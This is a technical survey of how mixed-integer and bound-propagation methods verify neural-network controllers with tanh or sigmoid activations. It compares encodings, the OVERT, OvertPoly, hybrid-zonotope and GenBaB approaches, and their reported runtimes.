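A bound with n segments has n + 1 hat functions, which contain n + 1 max operations and n − 1 min operations. Using one binary variable per operation requires 2n binaries for one bound and 4n for the upper and lower bounds together. OVERT's bounds for tanh have four segments each, so they need 16 binaries. If the breakpoints of the two bounds are merged, the pair has six segments and needs three binaries in a logarithmic encoding.

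### Counting variables

The table below gives the counts for one neuron with 4, 8 and 16 segments. The counts exclude z, y and simple limits such as λᵢ ≥ 0. The first five rows assume that the two bounds share their breakpoints, as shifted approximations do. The last row includes three constraints for each max, four for each min and one to connect each bound to y.

| Encoding | Continuous variables | Binaries | Constraints |
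|---|---|---|---|
| SOS2 | 5 / 9 / 17 | 0 (one SOS2) | 4 / 4 / 4 |
| One binary per segment | 5 / 9 / 17 | 4 / 8 / 16 | 10 / 14 / 22 |
| Logarithmic, shared weights | 5 / 9 / 17 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 8 / 10 / 12 |
| Logarithmic, disaggregated | 8 / 16 / 32 | 2 / 3 / 4 | 8 / 10 / 12 |
| Incremental | 4 / 8 / 16 | 3 / 7 / 15 | 9 / 17 / 33 |
| OVERT's hat functions | 16 / 32 / 64 | 16 / 32 / 64 | 56 / 112 / 224 |

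For a network of 600 neurons, about as many activations as the cart benchmark has over five seconds, the totals are:

| Encoding | Continuous variables | Binaries | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS2 | 3,000 / 5,400 / 10,200 | 0 (600 SOS2s) | 2,400 / 2,400 / 2,400 |
| One binary per segment | 3,000 / 5,400 / 10,200 | 2,400 / 4,800 / 9,600 | 6,000 / 8,400 / 13,200 |
| Logarithmic, shared weights | 3,000 / 5,400 / 10,200 | 1,200 / 1,800 / 2,400 | 4,800 / 6,000 / 7,200 |
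| Logarithmic, disaggregated | 4,800 / 9,600 / 19,200 | 1,200 / 1,800 / 2,400 | 4,800 / 6,000 / 7,200 |
| Incremental | 2,400 / 4,800 / 9,600 | 1,800 / 4,200 / 9,000 | 5,400 / 10,200 / 19,800 |
| OVERT's hat functions | 9,600 / 19,200 / 38,400 | 9,600 / 19,200 / 38,400 | 33,600 / 67,200 / 134,400 |

These counts are a poor guide to how hard the model is to solve. With eight segments per neuron, the 600 neurons have 8⁶⁰⁰ combinations of segments whether the model uses 4,800 binaries or 1,800. How quickly the solver rules out combinations depends on the LP relaxation and how each branch changes that relaxation.

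### What the solver sees before it branches

The solver's first bound comes from the LP relaxation, which drops the SOS2 condition and the requirement that binaries be whole numbers. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues define two standards for this relaxation in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. A formulation is sharp if its relaxation allows only the convex hull of the set it models, which is the smallest convex region containing that set. A sharp formulation is ideal if the binaries are whole numbers at every vertex of the relaxation. Because an LP solver usually returns a vertex, an ideal formulation of a single neuron needs no branching when solved alone.

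We can check most of the encodings directly:

- **SOS2.** Without the SOS2 condition, the weights can be any that sum to 1, so (z, y) ranges over exactly the convex hull of the band.
- **One binary per segment.** This is sharp, since setting b₁ = λ₀ + λ₁ and bᵢ = λᵢ for the other segments satisfies the constraints for any weights. It is not ideal. With three segments, one vertex has λ₀ = λ₁ = ½ and b₁ = b₃ = ½, which half-selects the third segment although the point lies on the first.
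- **Disaggregated logarithmic.** The two constraints for each bit together force bₖ = Σ cᵢₖ(pᵢ + qᵢ). At a vertex a single weight equals 1, so every bₖ is 0 or 1 and the formulation is ideal.
- **Logarithmic with shared weights.** Lyu and colleagues prove that this is ideal for any Gray code, both for breakpoints and for polygons.
- **Incremental.** The vertices of the chain of inequalities are rows of ones followed by zeros, so this is ideal too.

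Akinwande and colleagues describe the disaggregated encoding's relaxation as tighter than that of the version with one binary per segment. For a single neuron, both relaxations allow the same values of z and y, so they differ only in the values they allow for the binaries.

OVERT's hat-function encoding is not sharp. The relaxation treats each max and min separately, so several hats can be partly raised at once. In the tanh example, the convex hull of the band allows y up to 0.220 at z = 0. Even if every constraint uses the tightest possible range for its variables, the relaxed hat functions allow at least 0.986, which is more than tanh reaches anywhere on the interval. A solver's preprocessing may tighten this bound.

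Even a sharp relaxation leaves a gap that more segments cannot close. Suppose a network has one input x in [−4, 4] and returns the sum of two neurons, tanh(x) and tanh(−x), which is always 0. At x = 0, the convex hull of the tanh curve extends up to 0.412, so the relaxation allows a sum of 0.825. No piecewise-linear band around the curve can lower this value, because it comes from the hull of the exact curve.

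We can shift Warwicker and Rebennack's approximations for tanh to make bounds. Before branching, the upper bound on the sum is between 0.825 and 1.06 with three segments, and between 0.825 and 0.832 with 19. After branching finishes, it is at most 0.234 with three segments and at most 0.0071 with 19. Almost all the benefit of the finer partition therefore depends on branching.

The exception is a pre-activation interval that lies entirely to the right of 0, where tanh is concave. There, the tangents that form the upper bound already describe a convex region, and adding tangents does improve the first bound. The same is true of the lower bound when the interval lies entirely to the left of 0. A property that depends only on these bounds needs no branching on that neuron.

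### Loose constants and combined inputs

The ReLU encoding multiplies its binary variable by the endpoints of the pre-activation interval. Constants that switch a constraint on or off in this way are called big-M constants, and the relaxation weakens as they grow. At v = 0, the relaxed ReLU can return −lu/(u − l), which is ½ on [−1, 1] but 5 on [−10, 10]. If the true range is [−1, 1] and the verifier proved only [−10, 10], the relaxation is ten times looser than necessary at that point. OVERT's hat functions also depend on big-M constants, which Sidrane and colleagues take from the ranges they have already computed for each variable.

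Encodings with weights on breakpoints contain no big-M constants, but a loose pre-activation interval still weakens them by enlarging the convex hull. For tanh at z = 0, widening the interval from [−4, 4] to [−10, 10] raises the top of the hull from 0.412 to 0.657. This effect is limited because tanh never exceeds 1.

Sharpness for one neuron also doesn't account for how z depends on the neuron's inputs. Anderson and colleagues show this with a ReLU applied to the sum of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1. When the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the sum is 0. The usual encoding's relaxation allows an output of 5 at that point, while the convex hull over all ten inputs allows only 0.

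Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, describe an ideal formulation that closes this gap for a neuron whose activation has any number of linear pieces. It may need exponentially many inequalities, so they start with a few and add others only when the current solution violates them. They tested it on quantized networks, whose activations are step functions, so its value for sigmoid or tanh bounds is unknown.

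### What a branch does

To branch on an SOS2 constraint, a solver picks a breakpoint zₖ. It sets every weight after zₖ to zero in one subproblem and every weight before zₖ to zero in the other. This splits the pre-activation interval at zₖ and shrinks the convex hull in each subproblem. Branching on a binary variable in the incremental encoding produces the same split.

Branching on one binary per segment produces unbalanced subproblems. Setting bᵢ = 1 leaves a single segment, which restricts the problem a lot, but setting bᵢ = 0 removes only that segment. With 16 segments, the second subproblem still has 15, and if the removed segment was in the middle, the convex hull may not change.

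Some bits of a logarithmic encoding are more useful for branching than others. In the four-segment example, b₁ splits the interval in the middle, but setting b₂ = 0 leaves the first and last segments, whose convex hull still spans the whole interval. Huchette and Vielma's "zig-zag" encodings address this problem. According to *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* (2017), they keep the size and strength of the logarithmic encodings while branching much better. *Spatial branch-and-bound for nonconvex separable piecewise linear optimization* instead treats the optimisation problem as continuous, without SOS2 conditions or binaries.

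A good branch on one neuron may still leave the overall bound unchanged. In the network that adds tanh(x) and tanh(−x), splitting the first neuron at 0 lowers the bound to about 0.537 for x ≤ 0 but leaves it at 0.825 for x ≥ 0, even with extremely fine segments, because the second neuron's weights still span its whole interval and its hull is as loose as before. The overall bound is the larger of the two, so it falls to about 0.537 only after the solver also splits the second neuron at 0. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the solver may need many such splits before a subproblem's bound proves the property for that subproblem.

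### Measured solving times

Lyu and colleagues timed several encodings on a marketing problem. The task is to design a product that maximises expected purchases, where each customer type's probability of buying is a sigmoid of the product's features. Each of the 20 random instances has 70 sigmoids. The researchers cut each curve into about 50 pieces, enclosed each piece in a polygon, and varied how many tangents formed its sides. The table gives the Gurobi solver's mean times in seconds, with the number of instances that reached the 30-minute limit in brackets.

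| Encoding | Fewest tangents | Most tangents |
|---|---|---|
| SOS2, merged breakpoints | 1,620 (18) | 1,531 (17) |
| Incremental, merged breakpoints | 74 (0) | 1,412 (6) |
| Logarithmic, merged breakpoints | 91 (0) | 1,230 (9) |
| Binary zig-zag, merged breakpoints | 173 (0) | 818 (3) |
| Disaggregated logarithmic, polygons | 163 (1) | 329 (0) |
| Balanced Gray code, polygons | 135 (1) | 251 (0) |
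| Biclique cover, polygons | 79 (0) | 199 (0) |

The biclique cover is a related logarithmic encoding that groups the polygons' corners differently. Extra tangents slow the merged encodings most, because each tangent adds breakpoints and therefore segments, without adding polygons.

Gurobi's built-in SOS2 handling uses the fewest variables and constraints of the encodings counted above, yet it failed on most instances. It was among the fastest methods on the robot-arm problem with coarse bounds, but began to time out there too with finer ones. Anyone building a verifier would therefore have to test it on the networks they want to verify.

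The same marketing problem gives some idea of how much longer a more precise encoding takes to solve. SCIP, a solver that handles the sigmoids directly, ran on a single thread and reached a ten-minute limit on 18 of 20 instances. On one of these, it had shown only that the optimum lay between 0.7244 and 0.8352. A coarse MILP lowered the upper bound to 0.7633 in 2.4 seconds, and a finer one lowered it to 0.7250 in 73 seconds. These times do not transfer to neural networks, because the marketing problems have no layers of neurons feeding into one another.

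Akinwande and colleagues replaced the one binary per simplex in the verifier OvertPoly with the disaggregated logarithmic encoding and timed both versions on two closed-loop benchmarks. The time fell from 520 to 354 seconds (32%) on TORA, a version of the cart benchmark, and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds (16%) on Unicycle, a model of a car. They conclude that the number of binaries is not the main factor in solving time.

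That reading is plausible, but besides changing the number of binaries, the logarithmic version has more continuous variables and an ideal formulation, so part of the saving could come from the better relaxation. Strengthening the relaxation had mixed effects in their tests. Adding 100 of Anderson and colleagues' inequalities for ReLUs cut the time on TORA to 305 seconds but raised it on Unicycle to 2,285 seconds.

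The binaries in this comparison encode the plant's dynamics, such as the sine of an angle, not the activations. OvertPoly supports only ReLU controllers, which have their own binaries in both versions. Sidrane and colleagues noticed a similar pattern with OVERT. The solver was much more sensitive to binaries from the network than to those from the plant, and adding segments to the plant's bounds did not immediately make the problem harder. With a sigmoid or tanh controller, the segments would belong to the network, so neither result shows that extra segments would add little solving time.

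## Fixed piecewise-linear bounds in closed-loop verification tools

A closed-loop verifier cannot choose every breakpoint at the start, because the part of each curve that the system will visit is not yet known. OVERT therefore constructs new bounds for every time step and keeps them fixed while the MILP solver runs. Sidrane and colleagues released it in two parts, OVERT.jl, which builds the bounds, and OVERTVerify.jl, which assembles and solves the MILPs. They designed both for ReLU controllers, so the curves in most of their experiments come from the plant. Their only test with a tanh controller is small.

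### From the equations of motion to a MILP

The inverted pendulum shows how a run works. With the mass, length and gravity that Sidrane and colleagues chose, and a time step of 0.1, the angle θ and angular velocity ω change according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.1ωₜ and ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + 0.2 sin θₜ + 0.8uₜ,

where u is the torque that the network computes from θ and ω.

OVERT first rewrites the equations so that every nonlinear function has a single input. For the pendulum, this takes one new variable, v = sin θ. An expression such as sin(x² + y − log z) takes four, for x², log z, the sum inside the sine and the sine itself. A product of two variables has two inputs, so OVERT replaces xy with exp(log x + log y), after rescaling x and y to keep both logarithms defined. This turns one multiplication into three nonlinear functions, each with its own bounds and error.

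The next step is to bound each curve over the range its input can take. The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.2 radians, where the sine is nearly straight. A single secant stays within 0.005 of the sine there, a relative error of about 0.5%. The equation v = sin θ becomes two inequalities that keep v between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds.

OVERT then adds the network, using the plant's variables θ and ω as its inputs and u as its output. Because the variables are shared, the solver cannot pair a state with a torque that the controller would never apply in that state. The resulting MILP describes one time step of the whole loop.

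Finally, the solver minimises and maximises each state variable at the next time step. This takes 2n optimisation problems for a system with n state variables, or four for the pendulum. The results are the sides of a box that contains every state the system can reach at that step. A MILP solver tracks both the best solution it has found and a proven bound on the optimal value. OVERT uses the proven bound, so numerical error in the solution cannot make the box too small.

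### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid reachable sets

The simplest way to continue is to treat this box as the new starting set and repeat the process, which Sidrane and colleagues call the concrete approach. Each MILP covers only one time step, so it solves quickly. However, the box doesn't record how the state variables depend on each other, and the resulting loss of precision compounds over successive steps.

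A linear plant with no network shows how severe this can be. Suppose each time step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45° about the origin, and the starting set is an upright square centred there. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates that whole box, so the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the real set has turned through 360° and is back where it began. Control engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

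The symbolic approach avoids it by joining several copies of the one-step model into a single MILP. Each copy's output state is the next copy's input, and the solver computes a box only at the end. In the rotation example, a symbolic query over all eight steps returns the original square exactly. However, the MILP grows with every time step, because each step adds another copy of the plant and the network.

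OVERT's hybrid approach computes one-step boxes throughout and every so often runs a symbolic query that starts from the previous symbolic result. On the pendulum, the symbolic queries ended at steps 10, 20 and 25. For a controller with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, one-step boxes alone took less than 4 minutes but were too loose to prove the property. The hybrid run proved it in just under 12 minutes.

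The one-step boxes also determine where the breakpoints go. To bound the sine at step 7, OVERT takes the range of θ from the one-step box for that step. A symbolic query over ten steps therefore contains ten sets of bounds, each built for a different range. These bounds stay fixed while the solver runs, even if the solver derives a much smaller range for θ. If wrapping has made the box's range for θ three times too wide, the bounds need about three times as many segments for the same error.

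OVERT's partition is therefore fixed within each MILP but not over the whole run. It is partly adaptive because it depends on where the system might be, but OVERT has no step that adds segments to the curve responsible when a proof fails. The user can rerun it with more segments or longer symbolic queries, or split the starting set into smaller boxes. Sidrane and colleagues found in preliminary trials that splitting gave tighter reachable sets.

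### Testing feasibility instead

To prove safety without computing the reachable set, OVERT can add the violation to the MILP as a constraint and check whether a solution exists. For the pendulum at step 10, the MILP contains ten copies of the one-step model, the starting box and the constraint θ₁₀ ≤ −0.2167. If no solution exists, the pendulum is safe at step 10. Finding no solution at any of the 25 steps proves the property. The network has two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, so the last test covers 1,250 ReLUs.

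If a solution exists, it is a complete trajectory from a starting state to a violation. It may be spurious, so the user has to run the real system from the same starting state to check.

A feasibility test is looser than the real system only because of the bounds on the curves. It uses boxes around intermediate reachable sets only to choose the ranges for those bounds, so it can prove some properties that the reachable-set method cannot. However, each new property needs a new set of tests, whereas the same reachable sets can be used to check several properties. On a car benchmark, for example, the reachable sets never touched the goal region, which showed that the controller always fails to reach it within ten steps.

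### OVERT's experiments with ReLU controllers

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with dReal and NNV in 2021. They compared dReal with OVERT's feasibility tests because dReal decides whether formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers have solutions. NNV computes reachable sets by passing geometric shapes through the network and the plant. The pendulum's controller had two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs, and the controller for TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, had three. Each tool could run for up to 12 hours per problem.

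| Problem | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility | NNV | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 steps | 99 s, proved | 77 s, proved | 483 s, not proved | timed out |
| TORA, 15 steps | 232 s, proved | 79 s, proved | timed out | 12,655 s, proved |

NNV's sets for the pendulum were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. On TORA, NNV tracked nearly two million polytopes by step 8 because each ReLU can split a set in two.

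The gaps are large, but Sidrane and colleagues used both NNV and dReal for tasks they were not designed for. NNV handled only continuous-time systems at the time, so they added discrete-time support themselves, and they wrote a program to translate the control problems into dReal's input format. The results show that a specialised method beat adapted general tools in 2021, but they provide little evidence of how OVERT would compare with current tools.

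The largest TORA controller had three hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Computing its reachable sets took more than 18 hours, while the feasibility tests took less than 9 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers make the optimisation problems especially hard. Both methods compute a one-step box at every time step to get ranges for the plant's bounds, and the feasibility method does this within its 9 minutes. Nearly all of the 18 hours must therefore have gone into the symbolic queries at steps 5, 10 and 15, where the solver had to find the exact minimum and maximum of four state variables over several copies of the network.

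The number of state variables mattered less. An adaptive cruise control system with six variables and 55 time steps took only 1.24 times as long as the two-variable pendulum with the 50-neuron layers.

### The test with 25 tanh neurons

OVERT can replace a tanh neuron with piecewise-linear bounds, as it does with the sine in the pendulum dynamics. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on the pendulum with a controller that had one hidden layer of 25 tanh neurons. They made it smaller than their ReLU controllers because they did not expect the method to scale as well with smooth activations.

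Sidrane and colleagues computed reachable sets for 20 time steps, with symbolic queries at steps 10 and 20. At step 20, both the concrete and the hybrid box were close to the convex hull of simulated trajectories. The simulations can only underestimate the real reachable set, so a box that barely exceeds them must be tight. This shows that error from 25 separately bounded neurons can stay small over 20 steps of feedback. They give no runtime for the test and did not repeat it with a larger tanh network, so it is unclear how much computation this accuracy requires.

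Extra segments add little computation when they are in the plant's bounds, but they could add much more in a tanh network's bounds, because the pendulum and TORA each have only one curve per time step, a sine. With four segments in each of its bounds, that sine needs 16 binaries per time step, and doubling the segments adds another 16. A layer of 25 tanh neurons with the same number of segments per bound needs 400 binaries per time step, and doubling the segments adds another 400. A ReLU layer of that size needs at most 25.

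The number of segment combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A single sine with four segments has four cases at each time step, but 25 tanh neurons with four segments each have 4²⁵ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Twenty-five unstable ReLUs have 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Branch-and-bound does not have to visit every combination.

ReLU networks have a further advantage, because a ReLU whose input has a certain sign needs no binary. On a TORA controller with 300 ReLUs, Akinwande and colleagues found that 126 needed binaries, and better pre-activation intervals reduced this to 53. On Unicycle, the car model, only five of the controller's 500 ReLUs needed binaries. A tanh neuron can do without binaries only if its interval is so narrow that one pair of lines is accurate enough for the proof.

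With four segments per bound, OVERT's encoding would need 976 binary variables per control step for the cart benchmark's 61 smooth activations, and 9,760 for a symbolic query over all ten steps.

### OvertPoly: bounding whole functions before solving

OVERT's rewriting leaves the solver with many small constraints to combine. Akinwande and colleagues developed OvertPoly, which uses OVERT's bounds for functions of one variable but combines them into bounds for the whole update function before the solver starts.

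Its basic object is a bounding set, which is a grid of points with a lower and an upper value at each point. Joining neighbouring points into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) and interpolating the values across each triangle gives a band that contains the function. On Unicycle, one coordinate of the car's position changes at a rate of s cos φ, where s is the speed and φ the heading. OvertPoly builds this band in three stages:

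1. It bounds cos φ with OVERT's method and represents s exactly.
2. It extends both bounding sets to a shared grid of (φ, s) points and interpolates any missing values.
3. It multiplies the two, one grid cell at a time.

OvertPoly adds two bounding sets by summing their lower values and summing their upper values. For a product, it replaces both functions on each cell with constant ranges. If cos φ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 on a cell and s lies between 1 and 2, the product lies between 0.5 and 1.6. A grid point usually belongs to several cells, so OvertPoly gives it the lowest of their lower limits and the highest of their upper limits. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds still contain the product.

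OvertPoly can bound products more tightly by replacing constant ranges with McCormick envelopes, which are four linear inequalities that depend on the values of both factors. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, constant ranges allow xy to be anything from 0 to 1, but at x = y = ½ the McCormick inequalities allow only 0 to ½. Over five steps of Unicycle, the envelopes made the final reachable set 56% smaller in volume and raised the runtime from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

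For each state variable, OvertPoly also leaves out the parts of the model that the variable does not depend on. In the cruise control system, each update involves only two or three of the six variables. Leaving out the rest cut the runtime from 186 to 12 seconds.

In the revised version of their paper, Akinwande and colleagues compare OvertPoly with OVERTVerify and CORA, which passes geometric sets through the system without solving MILPs. The table gives runtimes, with the volume of the final reachable set in brackets (smaller is tighter).

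| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.12 s (0.0527) | 0.73 s (0.0524) | 0.71 s (1.84) |
| Cruise control | 12.3 s (0.0134) | 110.9 s (0.0132) | 4.8 s (684,000) |
| TORA | 562 s (0.666) | 984 s (0.643) | not proved (603) |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s (0.0000156) | 16,348 s (0.0000098) | not proved |

OvertPoly was 1.8 times as fast as OVERTVerify on TORA, 4.1 times as fast on Unicycle and 9 times as fast on cruise control. Its sets were at most 4% larger on the first three benchmarks but 59% larger on Unicycle, where the update function contains products. CORA crashed on Unicycle but proved the cruise control property despite its enormous set, because the property depends on only some of the variables.

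OVERTVerify took 984 seconds on TORA, compared with 18 hours in the 2021 experiments, although both controllers had three layers of 100 ReLUs. The later test used one-step boxes with no symbolic queries and ran on newer hardware. The choice of reachable-set method can evidently matter more than the choice of bounds.

How a network is trained also affects verification time. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with the same architecture, and OvertPoly's runtime fell from 562 seconds to 2. Doubling the neurons in each layer raised it only to 3 seconds. Sidrane and colleagues had earlier found that retraining a TORA controller with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero made reachable sets significantly faster to compute. The number of neurons and segments is therefore only a rough guide to verification time.

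None of these runtimes involves a smooth controller, because OvertPoly supports only ReLU networks. The Attitude benchmark, a simplified aircraft with six state variables, originally has a sigmoid controller, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a ReLU network that had twice as many neurons per hidden layer. They ran symbolic queries of up to 20 steps. OVERTVerify took more than three hours at a depth of three steps. OvertPoly took less than three hours at 20 steps, but its sets were by then several orders of magnitude looser. This is a useful test of how the two methods handle products in six dimensions. However, a proof about the replacement network does not apply to the original sigmoid controller, and the test does not show how either tool would perform on that controller.

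### Hybrid zonotopes

Another group of methods stores the segments in the description of a set. A zonotope is the set of points

c + g₁ξ₁ + … + gₘξₘ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each ξ can take any value from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope adds linear equations that the ξ's must satisfy and restricts some of them to exactly −1 or 1. These act as binary variables, and each combination of their values selects one convex piece. For example, the numbers 2b + ξ, with b equal to −1 or 1 and ξ between −1 and 1, form two separate intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. With k binaries, a hybrid zonotope can have up to 2ᵏ pieces.

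Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, used this to compute exact reachable sets for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Linear maps, intersections and unions of hybrid zonotopes are also hybrid zonotopes, so the method can propagate the set through the network and the plant with matrix operations. It leaves the combinatorial search to the end, when a MILP must be solved to check whether the reachable set intersects the unsafe set.

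Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent a sigmoid or tanh exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, enclose the curve in a chain of polygons, built in one of two ways. The first joins points on the curve with secants, then widens the result up and down by the largest error. The second uses OVERT's bounds, with the upper and lower bounds sharing their breakpoints. In both cases, N breakpoints give N − 1 polygons and N − 1 binary variables per neuron. With seven breakpoints, the OVERT version has 24 continuous variables per neuron instead of 16, and 14 equations instead of 11. But it is usually tighter, because the secant version is equally thick everywhere, even at breakpoints where the secants meet the curve.

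The method in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) can keep its partition fixed for longer than OVERT can. It builds one set that contains every possible transition of the closed loop over a chosen region of states. At each time step, it intersects this set with the current reachable set to get the next reachable set. Nothing has to be rebuilt, but the breakpoints must cover the whole region from the start, including parts that the system may never visit.

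Siefert and colleagues tested their method on a version of the pendulum with two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. From a small starting set, it took 312 seconds, compared with 0.5 for CORA, 0.2 for POLAR (another set-based tool), and 2,086 for NNV. From a larger set, with angles between 0 and 1 radian, it took 2,377 seconds and was the only one of the five tools tested to finish without its error growing out of control. However, the other tools kept their settings from the small set, and NNV also succeeded once the researchers divided the larger set into 160 parts.

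Building the sets and following them through all the time steps took only 8 seconds. More than 96% of the runtime went into replacing the reachable set with a simpler convex one every three steps, to stop the number of variables from growing. OVERT's hybrid approach involves the same trade-off in how often it returns to a box.

Zhang and colleagues did test a smooth controller, with two hidden layers of five tanh neurons, on a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a nonlinear spring. Their method works backwards from a target region to compute the states from which the system could reach it. If the target is the unsafe region and none of those states is a possible starting state, the system is safe. With seven breakpoints per neuron, the controller needs 60 binary variables for each time step. The computed sets contained every sampled state from which a simulation reached the target,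 as they should.

After each round, the method can rebuild the plant's bounds on smaller ranges, using the sets it has just computed. In the tanh test, a second round of this refinement brought no further improvement. The refinement does not change the network's enclosure. The method builds one seven-breakpoint enclosure of tanh over a single wide interval and uses it for all ten neurons throughout the run, so any error from those breakpoints remains. Zhang and colleagues give no runtime for this test, which uses fewer neurons than the 25 in OVERT's test.

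## Splitting activation intervals during branch-and-bound

Unlike a fixed partition, adaptive splitting can keep reducing its error during the search, but it needs a rule for choosing which intervals to split and where. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this choice is less clear for S-shaped functions than for piecewise-linear ones, and that refining too aggressively can create more cases than a verifier can handle. Shi and colleagues' GenBaB splits one neuron's interval at a time and chooses the neuron separately for each subproblem.

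### One iteration

GenBaB starts with ordinary bound propagation over the whole input region. If that already puts the lower bound on h above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GenBaB opens a pool of unsolved subproblems, each of which is a list of pre-activation intervals for the whole network. The pool initially contains one subproblem, with the intervals from the first run. Each iteration has seven steps:

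1. Take a subproblem from the pool.
2. Choose a neuron to split, using an estimate of how much each possible split would raise the lower bound on h.
3. Choose a cut point p in that neuron's interval [l, u], and make two copies of the subproblem, one with [l, p] and one with [p, u].
4. In each copy, compute one line below the activation and one above it on the new, shorter interval.
5. Add the split as a constraint on the neuron's input z, which is z ≤ p in one copy and z ≥ p in the other.
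6. Propagate linear bounds from h back to the network's inputs, which gives each copy a new lower bound.
7. Discard any copy whose bound is above zero and return the rest to the pool.

The property is proved once the pool is empty. If time runs out first, the result is unknown. In practice, each GenBaB iteration processes a batch of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

### How a cut narrows the band

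Step 4 needs a rule for drawing the lines. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), worked out which single line above an S-shaped curve leaves the least area between them. There are three cases:

- If the secant between the two ends of the interval lies above the curve, it is the best line. This happens when the secant is no steeper than the curve is at u.
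- If not, the best line is the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, provided that it lies above the curve at l.
- If that fails too, the best line starts on the curve at l and touches it again further right.

The last case has no closed-form solution, so their algorithm starts from the tangent at u and moves the point of contact left step by step. Every line it produces is a sound bound, so the algorithm can stop at any time. The rules for the lower line mirror these.

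For a tanh neuron with the interval [−2, 2], the secant and the midpoint tangent both cross the curve, so the upper line instead starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at about z = 0.77. This line is 0.582z + 0.199, and the lower line is 0.582z − 0.199, so the vertical gap between them is 0.398 everywhere. If the interval is split at 0, the lower line on [0, 2] is the secant, 0.482z, and the upper line is the tangent at z = 1, 0.420z + 0.342. The gap there averages 0.280, and by symmetry it is the same on [−2, 0], so the split reduces the average gap by 30%.

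α,β-CROWN, the verifier that GenBaB extends, instead tunes its lines by gradient ascent to raise the bound on h.

### Carrying the split as a constraint

New lines alone are not enough, because bound propagation ends by minimising a linear function over the whole input region, including inputs that belong to the other half of the split. Akinwande and colleagues explain that plain bound propagation cannot use a constraint on a neuron's input because it bounds each neuron independently.

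The earlier example h(z) = 0.8z − tanh(z) + 0.1 on [0, 2] shows what goes wrong. After a cut at 1, the upper line on [1, 2] is 0.202z + 0.602, so in that half

h(z) ≥ 0.598z − 0.502.

The smallest value on [1, 2] is 0.095, which proves the property there. But if the verifier minimises over the original region [0, 2], it gets −0.502 at z = 0, which is worse than the bound of −0.18 from before the cut.

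GenBaB avoids this with a Lagrange multiplier, a technique it takes from β-CROWN, an earlier method for ReLU networks. In the half where z ≥ p, the quantity p − z is never positive. Adding β(p − z) to the bound, for any β ≥ 0, can therefore only lower it in that half, and the result is still a sound bound. In the example, the new bound is

0.598z − 0.502 + β(1 − z).

With β = 0.598, the terms in z cancel, leaving 0.095 for every z in [0, 2]. The verifier gets the right answer without restricting the region over which it minimises. In the other half, the extra term is β(z − p).

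With one neuron, it would be easier to shrink the input region directly. Deeper in a network, z depends on the inputs through other nonlinear functions, so splitting at z = p doesn't correspond to a simple cut of the input region. The verifier instead adds a multiplier for each split and searches for good values by gradient ascent. A poor value weakens the bound but doesn't make it unsound.

### Where to cut

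The simplest place to cut is the middle of the interval, but this can be wasteful. On [0, 4], tanh bends mostly on the left and is almost flat on the right. The table compares several cuts, using the least-area lines on each part:

| Cut point | Average gap on [0, 4] |
|---|---|
| No cut | 0.464 |
| 0.55, where tanh reaches half its final height | 0.201 |
| 2, the middle | 0.146 |
| 1.28, the cut with the least total area | 0.086 |

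GenBaB is designed to cut each interval where the total area between the bounding lines is smallest. Searching for that point during verification would take time at every split, so GenBaB computes cut points beforehand. For each interval in a grid between −5 and 5, it tries cut points 0.01 apart and stores the best one. During verification, it looks up the stored interval closest to the actual one. If that gives no valid cut, it uses the midpoint of the actual interval.

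Building the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 seconds for tanh, and the table takes up about 4 MB. Shi and colleagues build it once for each model and reuse it for every property.

The table determines where to cut a given interval, but it does not fix the partition in advance. The method is still adaptive because the property and the progress of the search determine which intervals are cut and how many times. A neuron that never blocks the proof keeps its original pair of lines.

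### Which neuron to cut

Choosing the neuron is harder because a network has hundreds of candidates, and computing full bounds for each would be far too slow. Shi and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each split with a shortcut.

During the first run, GenBaB stores linear bounds on every neuron's input in terms of the network's inputs. To assess a split, it computes new lines for the split neuron's activation and uses them to bound h in terms of the neuron's input z. It then substitutes the stored bounds on z to bound h directly in terms of the network's inputs. For example, suppose one half of the split gives h ≥ 2z − 1, and the first run gave z ≥ 0.5x + 0.1 for an input x between 0 and 1. Then h ≥ x − 0.8, which is lowest at x = 0, so the estimate for that half is −0.8.

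An older heuristic for ReLU networks, BaBSR, stops the propagation early and ignores the remaining linear terms, which takes less computation but is less precise. An error in either estimate cannot make a proof unsound, because the estimates only rank the candidates. But it can waste a split, which doubles the work below it in the search tree.

### The intervals that stay as they were

After a split, GenBaB updates only the split neuron's interval. Keeping the later layers' intervals fixed greatly reduces the computation for each subproblem and also makes the shortcut possible. Only the activation that takes the split neuron as input gets new lines, so GenBaB can reuse everything it has already computed for the layers after it.

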